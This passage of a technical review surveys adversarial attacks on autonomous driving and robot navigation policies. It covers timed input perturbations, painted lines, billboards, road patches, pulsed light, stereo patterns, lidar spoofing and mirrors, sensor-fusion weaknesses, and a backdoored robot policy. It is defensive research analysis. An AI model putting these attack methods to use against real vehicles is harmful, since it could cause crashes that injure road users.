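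Sahu and colleagues suggest that these attacks work only when the disturbance covers something important at a critical moment. They may be right, but ordinary variation between runs would produce the same irregular results. Repeating each setting on several routes, with as many clean runs for comparison, would help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, it is plausible but not established that corrupting two frames per second is enough to cause a crash.

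### Timing and location

Better evidence that a few well-timed errors can cause a crash comes from simpler simulations. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, attacked policies that had learned by trial and error to turn left across oncoming traffic. Their attacker could change the policy's input $s_t$ at only a few steps:

$$s'_t = s_t + x_t\delta_t, \qquad \sum_t x_t \le \Gamma.$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the attacker attacks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\delta_t$ is a perturbation within a fixed budget, and $\Gamma$ is the maximum number of attacks, which is far below the number of steps in the drive. The researchers trained a second policy to choose when to attack and which wrong action to provoke, and rewarded it for causing safety violations such as collisions. In most settings, this policy caused a collision in more than 90% of drives, attacking about three steps on average.

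That small number of steps is enough because the dangerous part of a left turn lasts only a few seconds. Suppose the car needs three seconds to cross the oncoming lane. An oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time, so setting off is safe if the vehicle is 60 metres away but not if it is 35 metres away. A false command to go can put the car in the other vehicle's path, and if the car brakes when the next correct input arrives, it may stop there. On an empty road, the same command would only make the car speed up briefly.

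An attacker can also predict these moments. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict what a simulated car would do over the next few steps. At each step, their attack compared how far different wrong actions would move the car from the middle of the road, and attacked only if the predicted change was large enough. In one example, it did not attack at step 36 but did at step 64, because it predicted serious damage three steps later. Attacking one step was enough in this simulator, whereas an earlier method needed to attack 25% of all steps.

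Later work on this kind of policy supports the idea that the timing of an attack is decisive. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) states that the best time to attack at an intersection is often while the car is crossing it. It also argues that strictly limiting the number of attacks makes it harder for the attacking policy to explore and learn. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) concludes from earlier results that safety failures often depend mainly on a few critical states or moments.

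These attackers had far more control than someone with a printed patch or a source of interference. They observed the policy's inputs at every step and could alter them directly at the chosen moment. Someone who blurs a camera without knowing where the car is can only hit a danger period by chance. On a 113-second drive with a single three-second danger period, a one-second burst of blur at a random time overlaps that period only about 4% of the time. Blurring two frames every second ensures that some bad frames fall within the period, but the policy may correct itself during the clean frames in between.

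A patch solves the timing problem because the car always reaches it at the same point on the road. The attacker can place it at a junction, or on a bend with a wall close to the lane. The 1° error from the bicycle model takes 1.6 seconds to become dangerous when the car has 0.8 metres to spare, but only 0.8 seconds when it has 0.2 metres.

Location within the image also matters. In Guo and Song's experiment, dirt over a hazard did more harm than the same dirt elsewhere. If the agent follows GPS targets, a nearby target in the middle of the lane pulls a misled car back, but a target beyond a bend can pull it towards the opposing lane, in the same direction as the attack, and make the error worse.

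## Altered scenes and interference with the camera

An attacker without access to the car's software has to alter the scene or disturb the camera. Researchers have tested both, but rarely on an end-to-end policy driving a real vehicle.

### What a pattern has to survive

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, list the difficulties of attacking a driving model with a pattern on a roadside billboard. The attacker controls only the board, not the road and sky around it. The pattern can't be as faint as a digital perturbation, because the camera has to pick it up. Weather, dirt and the time of day change how its colours look, and printers can't reproduce every colour. The best pattern also varies with the car's distance from the board, but the attacker can print only one.

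The camera's image signal processor then alters the image again as it turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. Many of these processors are proprietary (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, *Lights, Camera, Attack*, 2026), so it is hard to calculate exactly what the policy will receive.

The car's own movement also changes what the camera sees. If a pattern makes the car steer right, the next image shows more of the right side of the road and no longer matches the images the attacker prepared for. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, measured this effect on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They optimised one set of road patches using a model of how the car would move in response, and another using only random shifts and rotations of the view. The longest patches pushed the car out of its lane in 100% of scenarios when optimised with the motion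 model and in 50% when optimised with random changes. For the shortest patches, the rates were 66% and 0%.

### Painted lines in a simulator

In 2019, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tried a simple pattern, black lines painted across the road. Their early paper, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), looked for the lines that changed the steering most. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues extended the work in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019). Their main target was a policy in the CARLA simulator that had learned from human driving and turned a camera image, the car's speed and a route command directly into steering, throttle and brake.

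CARLA doesn't provide gradients, so the team used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next pattern to try. The most effective search goal was the total absolute difference from the policy's normal steering. With this goal, 600 runs per scenario gave the following results:

| Scenario | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
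|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

These percentages don't show how often a given line would cause a crash, because the search picked the pattern for each run and favoured patterns similar to those that had already worked.

A more obvious goal, pushing the sum of all steering angles as far as possible in one direction, caused collisions in only 9.5% of right-turn runs. The policy often steered back after a swerve, and the two movements cancelled out in the sum, so the search could score a drive that had left its lane as almost normal.

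Boloor and colleagues also examined which parts of an image most influenced the policy. In one right turn without an attack, the policy followed the yellow centre line and steered right, with a command of +0.58. With lines painted on the road, the command changed to −0.18, a left turn. The painted lines had the most influence, much as the kerb did in an ordinary left turn. The team suspects that the policy mistook the lines for a kerb, though this rests on a single case.

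Some patterns also made the car take a different turn at a junction without breaking any traffic rules. This worked for five of the six combinations of intended and false direction, in 1.4% to 25.9% of attempts. No pattern made the car turn left when it should have gone straight.

*Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) replaced Bayesian optimisation with a gradient-based search and tested it in 40 CARLA scenarios. The new search found more effective patterns with far fewer simulated drives. None of this work used a real car.

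### Billboards

Zhou and colleagues printed their pattern on a billboard measuring about 1.8 by 1.2 metres and put it beside a straight campus road. A person drove past it at 32 km/h while a camera recorded the view. The team then ran a steering network based on NVIDIA's 2016 design on the video. The network never controlled the car, so this was an open-loop test.

| Conditions | Intended direction | Predicted error | Error with the printed board | Frames with an error above 19.8° |
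|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny | right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk | left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk | right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy | left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy | right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

The printed boards had only 32% to 77% of the predicted effect. Even so, the deviation exceeded 19.8° in 268 of the 900 frames. The team treats anything above this threshold as dangerous because a car heading 19.8° off course at that speed drifts a metre sideways in a third of a second.

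However, a steering error changes a car's heading only gradually. In the bicycle model, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles would drift about 0.6 metres in that time if its front wheels were 19.8° off. But one of the study's datasets records the angle of the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels. If the network also outputs a steering-wheel angle, the drift would be only about 4 centimetres, and the error would have to last about 1.5 seconds to take the car out of its lane.

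In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) attacked an end-to-end driving network with a video billboard, which, unlike a printed one, can react to the car. According to NYU Tandon, the team's engineering school, the display adapts to the car's position and angle to steer it along a path the attacker has chosen. A journal version, *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022), followed.

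Other researchers tried to make the pattern less conspicuous or more mobile. *PhysGAN* (2020) presents a roadside advertisement that looks almost identical to the original. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues put the screen on another moving vehicle, but they targeted object detectors that recognise things such as traffic signs, not an end-to-end policy.

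### The dirty-road patch

Sato and colleagues attacked a version of openpilot from December 2019. It was a modular system, not an end-to-end policy, because a network detected the lane lines and a separate controller steered between them. Their patch, which looked like a dirty road repair, left the real lane lines visible but made the network detect lines that bent to one side.

Openpilot limits how quickly the steering can change. At 72 km/h, one misread frame can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives, so the patch has to mislead the network over many consecutive frames. The team tested the patch by adding it digitally to 80 scenarios based on recorded drives. In at least 97.5% of them, the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. The car took about 0.9 seconds on average to leave its lane.

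For the physical tests, the team printed a one-twelfth-scale model of the road and patch and placed it in front of openpilot's camera. They had calculated that the patch would cause a steering command of 23.4° to the left, and they measured 24.5°. Without the patch, the command was 0.9° to the right. With the camera stationary, the command stayed between 20° and 24° to the left under 12 lighting conditions.

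The researchers then drove a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside its lane. They fed false lane detections from a simulation into openpilot instead of laying a patch. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false detections and in none of the ten without them. The collision warning sounded in five of the crashes, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. This is weak evidence of how the brake would respond to a real obstacle, because such systems often use radar, which cardboard reflects poorly.

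The team tested each step from a printed pattern to a collision, but did not test the whole sequence in one run. Vibration, motion blur or an unexpected approach could weaken the effect of a full-size patch before the car left its lane.

### Reconstructed three-dimensional scenes

In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering* (2023), Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues address the problem of transferring attacks from simulation to the real world. They point out that earlier gradient-based attacks, including the video billboard, added patterns to images of existing simulated scenes and had not been shown to transfer to a real vehicle.

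The method uses photographs of the place where the car will drive to build a neural radiance field, a learned three-dimensional model that can produce an image from any viewpoint. The researchers insert an object into this model, let the policy drive past it and calculate how each colour on the object affects the car's whole path. The object keeps a consistent shape and colouring as the car moves, and the calculation accounts for the car's response to earlier images.

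They tried this on coloured cars and fire hydrants in CARLA, then on a real radio-controlled car that followed an indoor track using an image-based policy. For the real car, the object was a flat square pattern. The table gives the total deviation from the intended path, on separate scales for CARLA and the real car:

| Test | No attack | Random colours | Optimised colours in the reconstruction | Optimised colours in the target scene |
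|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight | 1,166 | 1,193 | 2,347 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 1,476 | 4,105 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 1,158 | 4,125 | 2,240 |
| Real car, pattern inserted into its camera images | 48 | 46 | 157 | 248 |
| Real car, pattern on a monitor | 48 | 47 | 157 | 76 |

In the two tests on the real car, the pattern added 200 to the car's deviation when the team inserted it into the camera images, but only 28 when a monitor displayed it, a reduction of 86%. The monitor results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 48 over five attempts. Still, the car sometimes left the track, which it never did with random colours. The team suspects that the monitor changed the pattern's appearance.

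This physical attack targeted an end-to-end policy driving a real but very small vehicle. The researchers had trained the policy themselves and had full access to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also misled small robots with printed patches, but they did not have access to the robots' models.

### Sound and electromagnetic interference

An attacker can also disturb the camera's hardware without altering the scene. Some cameras have an image stabiliser, which measures shaking with motion sensors and compensates for it. Sound can disturb these sensors, so the stabiliser corrects for movement that isn't there and blurs the picture. Electromagnetic interference can inject false signals after an image is captured but before it is processed, which produces coloured strips in the picture.

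Sahu and colleagues tested TransFuser and InterFuser with blur and coloured strips based on acoustic and electromagnetic attacks on cameras. They added these effects directly to the simulated camera images. Their results therefore show how end-to-end agents drive with such images, but not whether an attacker could produce the images in a moving car. For example, the acoustic attack doesn't work on a camera without a stabiliser.

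### Pulsed light

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and combine them into one image, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Long exposures capture detail in dark areas and short ones in bright areas. The method relies on constant lighting, which Domeke and colleagues disrupted with a flashing light that adds different amounts of light to different exposures. The combined image can then be darker than it would be without the flashing light.

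The effect depended heavily on the camera. Compared with steady light of the same measured brightness, pulsed light darkened half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames and about a third of a Wyze security camera's frames by at least 80%. Two other cameras mostly produced brighter images. Pulsed light also cut brightness by at least half in 27% of frames from a camera that wasn't using HDR, so inconsistent HDR exposures can't explain all of the darkening.

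In simulation, the attack worked best at night and at close range. It weakened sharply beyond about ten metres, so a fast-moving car would pass through the affected area quickly. In daylight, it changed the image's brightness by less than about 8% even at the shortest distance.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side. Software finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted. With a focal length of $f$ pixels, a distance $B$ between the lenses and a shift of $d$ pixels, the depth is

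$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

Suppose $fB$ is 400 and a van is 20 metres away, so each point on it shifts by 20 pixels. If the van has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 25 or 15 pixels. It would then place the van at 16 metres or about 27 metres, respectively.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to control such errors. They could make obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2. They found similar weaknesses in two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with lidar.

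The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team also tested the attack on a real vehicle by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of another car. The vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the car was closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The attack also worked in CARLA at speeds up to 40 km/h.

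Making an obstacle appear too far away is probably more dangerous than causing a false stop, because the car may brake too late or not at all. The braking test covered only the opposite error, making an obstacle appear too close. Ordinary fences and other regularly spaced objects can also confuse stereo cameras, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker.

The algorithms and networks in the study estimate depth, and none is an end-to-end driving policy. A policy that never calculates stereo depth doesn't have this weakness, though the same pattern could still mislead it in another way.

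### Tests on commercial driving systems

In 2019, Tencent's security researchers attacked a Tesla model already on sale. Sato and colleagues report that the researchers put white stickers on a road without lane markings, and Tesla's Autopilot followed the stickers as if they were lane lines. Autopilot used a neural network to detect lanes, so the test doesn't show how an end-to-end policy would respond. Real lane lines also make this kind of attack much harder. Sato and colleagues digitally added a false line to roads that already had markings. The longest line they tried pushed openpilot out of its lane in 54% of scenarios, but the shortest did so in only 2.5%.

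In 2026, Domeke and colleagues tested their pulsed light on a comma 3X, a device that runs openpilot in ordinary cars. The car was parked outdoors with the light directly in front of it. The screen showed a green path when the road was empty, a red, blocked path when an object was ahead, and no path under pulsed light. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian became brighter and glare spread across the picture.

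Domeke and colleagues saw the path disappear from the screen, but they couldn't see openpilot's internal state and don't claim that its planning or control failed. They also compared the pulsed light only with no light, although their other camera tests included a steady light, so ordinary glare might have had the same effect. A test with a steady light would show whether the pulses matter, and a test with a moving car on a closed track would then show whether the car steers or brakes wrongly.

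## Perturbed laser scans and combined sensors

A printed pattern that misleads a camera has little effect on a laser scanner, which measures distance instead of colour. But scans can still be wrong, and a policy that drives directly from them has no map to check them against. Many cars carry both sensors, partly in the hope that one will make up for the other's errors.

### Small errors and plausible errors

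When a distance reading in a small robot's laser scan is too low, an obstacle seems nearer than it is, and the robot may stop or swerve unnecessarily. When the reading is too high, the obstacle seems farther away, and the robot may drive too close. If the reading rises to the scanner's maximum range, the obstacle seems to disappear.

Suppose a robot faces a flat wall two metres away and measures a distance every 13°. It reads 2.00 metres straight ahead, then 2.05 and 2.23 metres at the next two angles on either side. If someone steps in front of it at 0.8 metres, about three neighbouring readings drop by 1.2 metres, which is a large but plausible change. Raising and lowering alternate readings by 3 centimetres is a much smaller change, but the scan then shows a zigzag wall that isn't there. A test with a perturbation budget of 5 centimetres per reading would include the zigzag but not the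 person, so a policy could pass it and still fail when an obstacle appears or disappears.

Errors can also be both large and implausible. For example, the laser noise that Wisniewski and colleagues simulated doesn't resemble a scan of any real room. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that a real object can produce only some of the possible point clouds, so an attacker who shapes an object has far fewer options than one who can move every point freely.

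Even a policy that takes a short scan of 15 readings can have dangerous inputs that ordinary testing misses. By the $\sqrt{n}$ rule, the worst change to those readings moves a linear policy's command only about four times as far as a typical random change, but real policies aren't linear.

### Unsafe inputs in a mapless robot policy

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to drive a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, without a map. Each policy received 15 laser distance readings, about 13° apart, and the distance and direction of the target. The policy output a forward speed and a turning rate, which determine the wheel speeds.

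The team then looked for inputs that made a policy break a safety rule, such as not moving towards an obstacle that the laser has detected. If $D$ is the set of inputs to which the rule applies, then

$$\text{Adversarial Rate} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{volume of the inputs in } D \text{ that break the rule}}{\text{volume of } D}.$$

A verification program estimates these volumes by splitting $D$ into smaller and smaller boxes instead of trying random points. An adversarial input in this sense need not be close to any correct scan. A sensor error could produce one, or the robot could drive to a place where it occurs.

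The rate gives equal weight to every combination of readings, including many that no real room could produce. A rate of 2% therefore doesn't mean that the robot misbehaves 2% of the time. To find out whether the unsafe inputs matter in practice, Corsi and colleagues started the simulated robot near them and counted collisions. They did this for five networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights for training:

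| Seed | Collisions in ordinary tests | Adversarial Rate | Collisions near the network's own adversarial inputs | Collisions near seed 0's adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.4% | 23% | – |
| 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.8% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.1% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.8% | 19% | 1% |

All five networks reached the target in at least 94% of ordinary runs, but they collided about 10 to 20 times as often when they started near their own adversarial inputs. Near the inputs that caused seed 0 to collide in 23% of runs, the other four networks collided about as rarely as usual (last column), so these starting points are not just difficult places, such as spots too close to a wall.

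An attacker who finds weak points in one network may therefore learn little about another, even if both had the same training. By contrast, the patches for the driving model TCP worked on closely related versions. The evidence is limited, though, because the team tried only seed 0's inputs on the other networks. Engineers also can't check one network and assume that a retrained version has the same weak points. In a simpler grid world, the unsafe regions moved even between snapshots from the same training run.

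The grid world also shows why ordinary testing can miss these inputs. Each network made about 120,000 moves without a collision, although the networks' Adversarial Rates were 0.05% to 0.09%. If those moves had sampled the inputs evenly, each network would have encountered roughly 60 to 110 unsafe ones. The robot evidently seldom encounters such inputs in normal driving, but a sensor error could produce one.

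A high success rate did not imply a low Adversarial Rate either. Among four navigation networks trained with TD3, the two with the best success rate (98%) had the highest Adversarial Rates, 6.5% and 4.5%. Corsi and colleagues also recommend small networks for safety-critical tasks, because the average Adversarial Rate rose from 1.7% for their smallest navigation networks to 4.6% for their largest. However, only the largest networks had a clearly higher rate, and the differences between the three smaller sizes were well within the variation between networks.

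An earlier study used ultrasound, which also gives a robot a list of distances. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning for Robot Navigation* (2021), Ibn Khedher and Rezzoug attacked a network that read 24 ultrasound sensors and chose between driving forward and three kinds of turn. Under FGSM attacks, the network chose correctly in 79% of cases at an attack strength of 0.1, 31% at 0.6 and about 22% above 0.7, which is slightly worse than guessing.

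Another attack, DeepFool, reduced accuracy to about 30% at every strength the researchers tried, even 0.01. This doesn't prove that a 1% error is enough to reduce accuracy that much, because DeepFool searches for the smallest input change that alters the network's output, and the strength setting probably didn't limit its changes in the same way. The researchers used recorded data, so they couldn't tell which mistakes would have caused a collision.

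### False and missing lidar points on cars

A car's lidar measures how long a pulse of light takes to return. If the delay is $\Delta t$ and the speed of light is $c$, the distance is $c\,\Delta t/2$, so an error of 100 nanoseconds moves a point by 15 metres. Light from an attacker's laser can look like an echo and create a false point. It can also interfere with real echoes, so that points disappear and leave a gap in the scan where there is an obstacle.

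Adding false points to a laser scan doesn't automatically make the car detect a false obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that existing attacks could rarely create an obstacle close in front of the car unless the attacker took the detection network into account. It also notes that changing the network's output doesn't by itself cause the intended driving mistake. Attackers have since gained much more control over the scan. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration with 140 false points and later ones with 4,200 and 16,000.

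Until recently, physical tests used parked cars or cars moving at walking pace, with the attacker at most 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. They hid an object in at least 96% of attempts until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance. If the object reappeared 20 metres ahead, the car would still hit it at about 22 km/h even if it immediately braked at 6 m/s². The team also added more than 1,000 false points while the car drove at the same speed.

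Some newer lidars mark their pulses so they recognise their own echoes, which defeats many older attacks. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues still removed more than 96% of the points within a 20° sector on three commercial lidars. At 20 metres, such a sector is 7 metres wide, or about two lanes.

In a separate test, they attacked a car controlled by Autoware, an open-source modular driving system. The car failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock parked car. This is strong evidence that a lidar attack can cause a crash in a modular system, but the test did not involve an end-to-end policy.

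Researchers usually consider hidden obstacles more dangerous than false ones because hidden ones are more likely to cause a fatal collision, as *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) explains. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, hiding an obstacle can cause a crash only if the attack continues without long gaps at close range and the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors. Lidar attacks can also disturb other parts of a modular system, such as the prediction of other vehicles' paths or the car's estimate of its own position.

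Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks that added false vehicles or removed real ones in recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, and tested nine detectors, one of which also used cameras. The detectors most robust to missing points tended to be the least robust to false ones, and one ranking accounted for 87% of the variation in the other. Detectors that scored higher on clean data were generally more vulnerable to false vehicles.

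The team traced this weakness to a common training technique that pastes scanned objects into other scenes. The technique probably trains a detector to identify a car-shaped group of points as a car wherever it appears. But the simulated attack also pasted real vehicle scans into new scenes, so it closely resembled the training data. A real attacker's points might be less realistic.

### Mirrors and shaped objects

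A mirror can mislead lidar without a second laser. If the mirror deflects a pulse away from the car, the lidar receives no echo from the object behind the mirror. If the pulse hits another surface and returns by way of the mirror, the lidar calculates the surface's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. With a mirror 5 metres away and a wall 3 metres from the mirror, a false point appears 8 metres from the lidar, behind the mirror. Marking the pulses does not prevent these errors, because the reflected light comes from the lidar itself.

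Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested mirror attacks on a Kia Soul running Autoware. The car stopped for phantom obstacles while driving itself at 8 km/h. The detector labelled one phantom as a car with 65% confidence, and 74% with larger mirrors. A mirror also made a traffic cone vanish from the car's grid of occupied space at every angle they tried. They didn't let the car drive itself towards the hidden cone, so this test shows a perception failure but not a collision.

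False stops can be dangerous too. In CARLA, Yahia and colleagues made a car brake from over 25 km/h for a phantom object at a junction, and the car behind drove into it. The following car used only a simple distance-keeping program, so the simulation may exaggerate the risk. Both cars used conventional driving software rather than a learned policy.

Unusually shaped objects can also alter a scan. The 2019 study of adversarial objects presented shapes designed to make a lidar record a misleading group of points. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes how Yulong Cao and colleagues extended the idea in 2021 with 3D-printed objects that both cameras and lidar failed to detect. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) presents natural-looking objects, designed without access to the model's internals, that mislead both camera detectors and detectors that combine camera and lidar data.

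These studies of lidar attacks on cars all test object detectors or modular systems that contain one. An end-to-end policy may have no separate detector to fool, so the reported success rates don't carry over to it. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a toolkit for testing lidar models against attacks, also leaves out driving and covers only two perception tasks.

### How a network combines camera and lidar

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three stages at which a system can combine sensor data. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a program combines their results. In data-level fusion, features from one sensor's data are added to the input from the other. In feature-level fusion, which most recent detectors use, a network turns each sensor's data into lists of numbers and mixes them before detecting any objects.

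Even with separate detectors, two sensors can't protect equally well against missed obstacles and false stops. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an obstacle but only one to cause a false stop. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, a false stop is harder to cause, but fooling one sensor is enough to hide a pedestrian. When the sensors disagree, the car can detect that something is wrong, but it needs further evidence to determine which sensor is at fault.

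Mixing features creates another problem. Suppose a policy brakes when

$$0.6\,c + 0.4\,l > 0.5,$$

where $c$ and $l$ are the evidence for an obstacle from the camera and the lidar. These weights are invented. With a pedestrian ahead and both values at 0.9, the sum is 0.9 and the car brakes. If an attack reduces $c$ to 0.1, the sum is 0.42 and the car drives on, although the lidar still shows the pedestrian clearly. The same attack on $l$ leaves a sum of 0.58, and the car brakes. The sensor with the larger weight is the weak point here. In a real network, the features may also have no fixed upper or lower limit, so a sufficiently extreme value from either sensor could outweigh the other.

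TransFuser mixes its sensors more thoroughly. *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced the policy, describes how it turns the lidar points into a grid seen from above and processes this grid alongside the camera image. At several stages, an attention layer updates the features of each image or grid region $i$ with a weighted sum over all regions of both:

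$$z_i' = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $v_j$ contains information from region $j$, and $a_{ij}$ determines how much of it region $i$ receives. The network computes both from the current inputs, so a corrupted part of the image can send wrong information into the lidar features and change how much weight the correct regions receive. The network then compresses everything into 512 numbers and predicts waypoints from them, and no step requires the data from the two sensors to be consistent.

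Lidar helps TransFuser when all its sensors work. On the CARLA Leaderboard's secret routes, *TransFuser* reports a driving score of 61.2 for the policy with lidar and 45.2 for a similar version without it. The version with lidar completed 87% of the route on average, compared with 66% without it, but its infraction penalty, which reflects how often the car broke rules, was almost the same. These tests used correct lidar data, so they don't show how well the policy withstands false data.

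### Attacks on one sensor of a fusion model

Cheng and colleagues tested the idea that lidar protects against camera attacks. They put patches into the camera images of six detectors that combine camera and lidar, and left the lidar data unchanged. For comparison, they also attacked BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. One set of patches lay on the road and was meant to hide everything nearby. Another covered part of a particular object to hide only that object. The first pair of columns gives mean average precision for all objects, and the second gives the detector's confidence in the target object:

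| Detector | Precision, clean | Precision, patch on road | Confidence, clean | Confidence, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
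| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch severely weakened both versions of BEVFusion but hardly affected the other four fusion models. It didn't affect BEVFormer either, which has no second sensor, so how a network uses its image features can matter more than whether it also has lidar.

The patches on objects worked against every model. They reduced confidence by an average of 79% in the fusion models and 90% in the camera-only BEVFormer, so lidar may have provided a little protection. In a test with a printed patch, average confidence in three pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. For this test, the team photographed a scene that matched existing lidar recordings and replaced only the front camera's images, so the new images and the lidar data were recorded at different times.

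Attacks on lidar alone can also defeat sensor fusion. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2022 attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that used false lidar points to compromise eight widely used perception algorithms, some of which also used cameras. The survey also describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together, so adding a third sensor doesn't guarantee safety.

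An attacker may be able to cause errors by delaying sensor data, without falsifying any measurement. If a lidar scan arrives 0.1 seconds late, a car crossing at 10 m/s appears one metre away from where the camera shows it. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar et al., 2025) found that delaying lidar by one frame reduced a fusion detector's precision for cars by up to 88.5%. Tracking cars over time depended more on the camera than on lidar, and delaying the camera by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73%.

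### Evidence from policies that drive

There is little direct evidence on how lidar attacks affect TransFuser and similar policies. When Sahu and colleagues attacked TransFuser, they left its lidar data unchanged. Continuous camera blur still reduced its driving score almost to zero, so correct lidar data didn't compensate for bad images. The experiment doesn't show how the policy would drive with false lidar points.

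TransFuser checks the lidar before creeping forward after a long standstill, so false points could keep the car stationary, and missing points could let it creep into a real obstacle. Whether either attack would work on a moving car depends on how strongly the learned features respond to lidar, and only a closed-loop test could establish that.

Clean lidar data also failed to protect a policy on a real robot. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes attacks on a TurtleBot3 whose policy used a camera and 36 laser distances. The attacker had tampered with the policy's training so that the policy would misbehave when a certain object came into view. The attack worked in up to 83.5% of cases, although the laser readings were correct throughout. The policy may have learned to ignore its laser when the object appeared, so the result doesn't show how well laser data would protect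 a policy trained without tampering.

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, attacked a complete driving policy in CARLA by delaying one of its inputs. The policy used front-camera images and numbers describing the car's motion and planned waypoints, but no lidar. A second policy learned when to attack and whether to replace the camera image or the numbers with an older version. It could attack only a limited number of times and received a reward only for causing collisions.

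Against a policy trained with PPO, this attack caused collisions at more than twice the rate of the strongest competing attack, with 17.8% fewer attempts. It also worked on a driving policy based on a vision-language model. Each input was a genuine measurement, so checking the image and the numbers separately might have found nothing wrong. However, the attacker had to observe the policy's inputs and replace them inside the car, which requires much more access than using a mirror or a laser at the roadside.

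The GPS rules that Wong and colleagues studied are a better model for using a second sensor as protection, because they work outside the network. If the designers had fed the GPS position only into the network, the corrupted image features could have outweighed it.

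## Map-based navigation under the same errors

There are four arguments that a robot with a map is safer than an end-to-end policy that gets the same noisy, missing or false measurements. The map combines many measurements, so one bad reading has little effect. Other sensors can check the robot's estimated position. The system stores that position and the obstacles as numbers that people and programs can inspect. Finally, a controller keeps steering the robot back to a planned path. These arguments hold up fairly well for small or random errors, but much less well for an error that lasts and looks consistent.

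### One cell of an obstacle grid

In many robots, each cell of the obstacle grid holds a running estimate of the probability $p$ that something occupies it. Programs usually store this as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that they can combine independent readings by adding them. Zero means even odds, and a negative value means the cell is probably free.

Suppose that a single "free" reading implies a 40% chance of an obstacle and a single "occupied" reading a 70% chance. They add $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.405$ and $\ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.847$ to the cell:

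| Readings so far | Log-odds | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Ten "free" | −4.05 | 1.7% |
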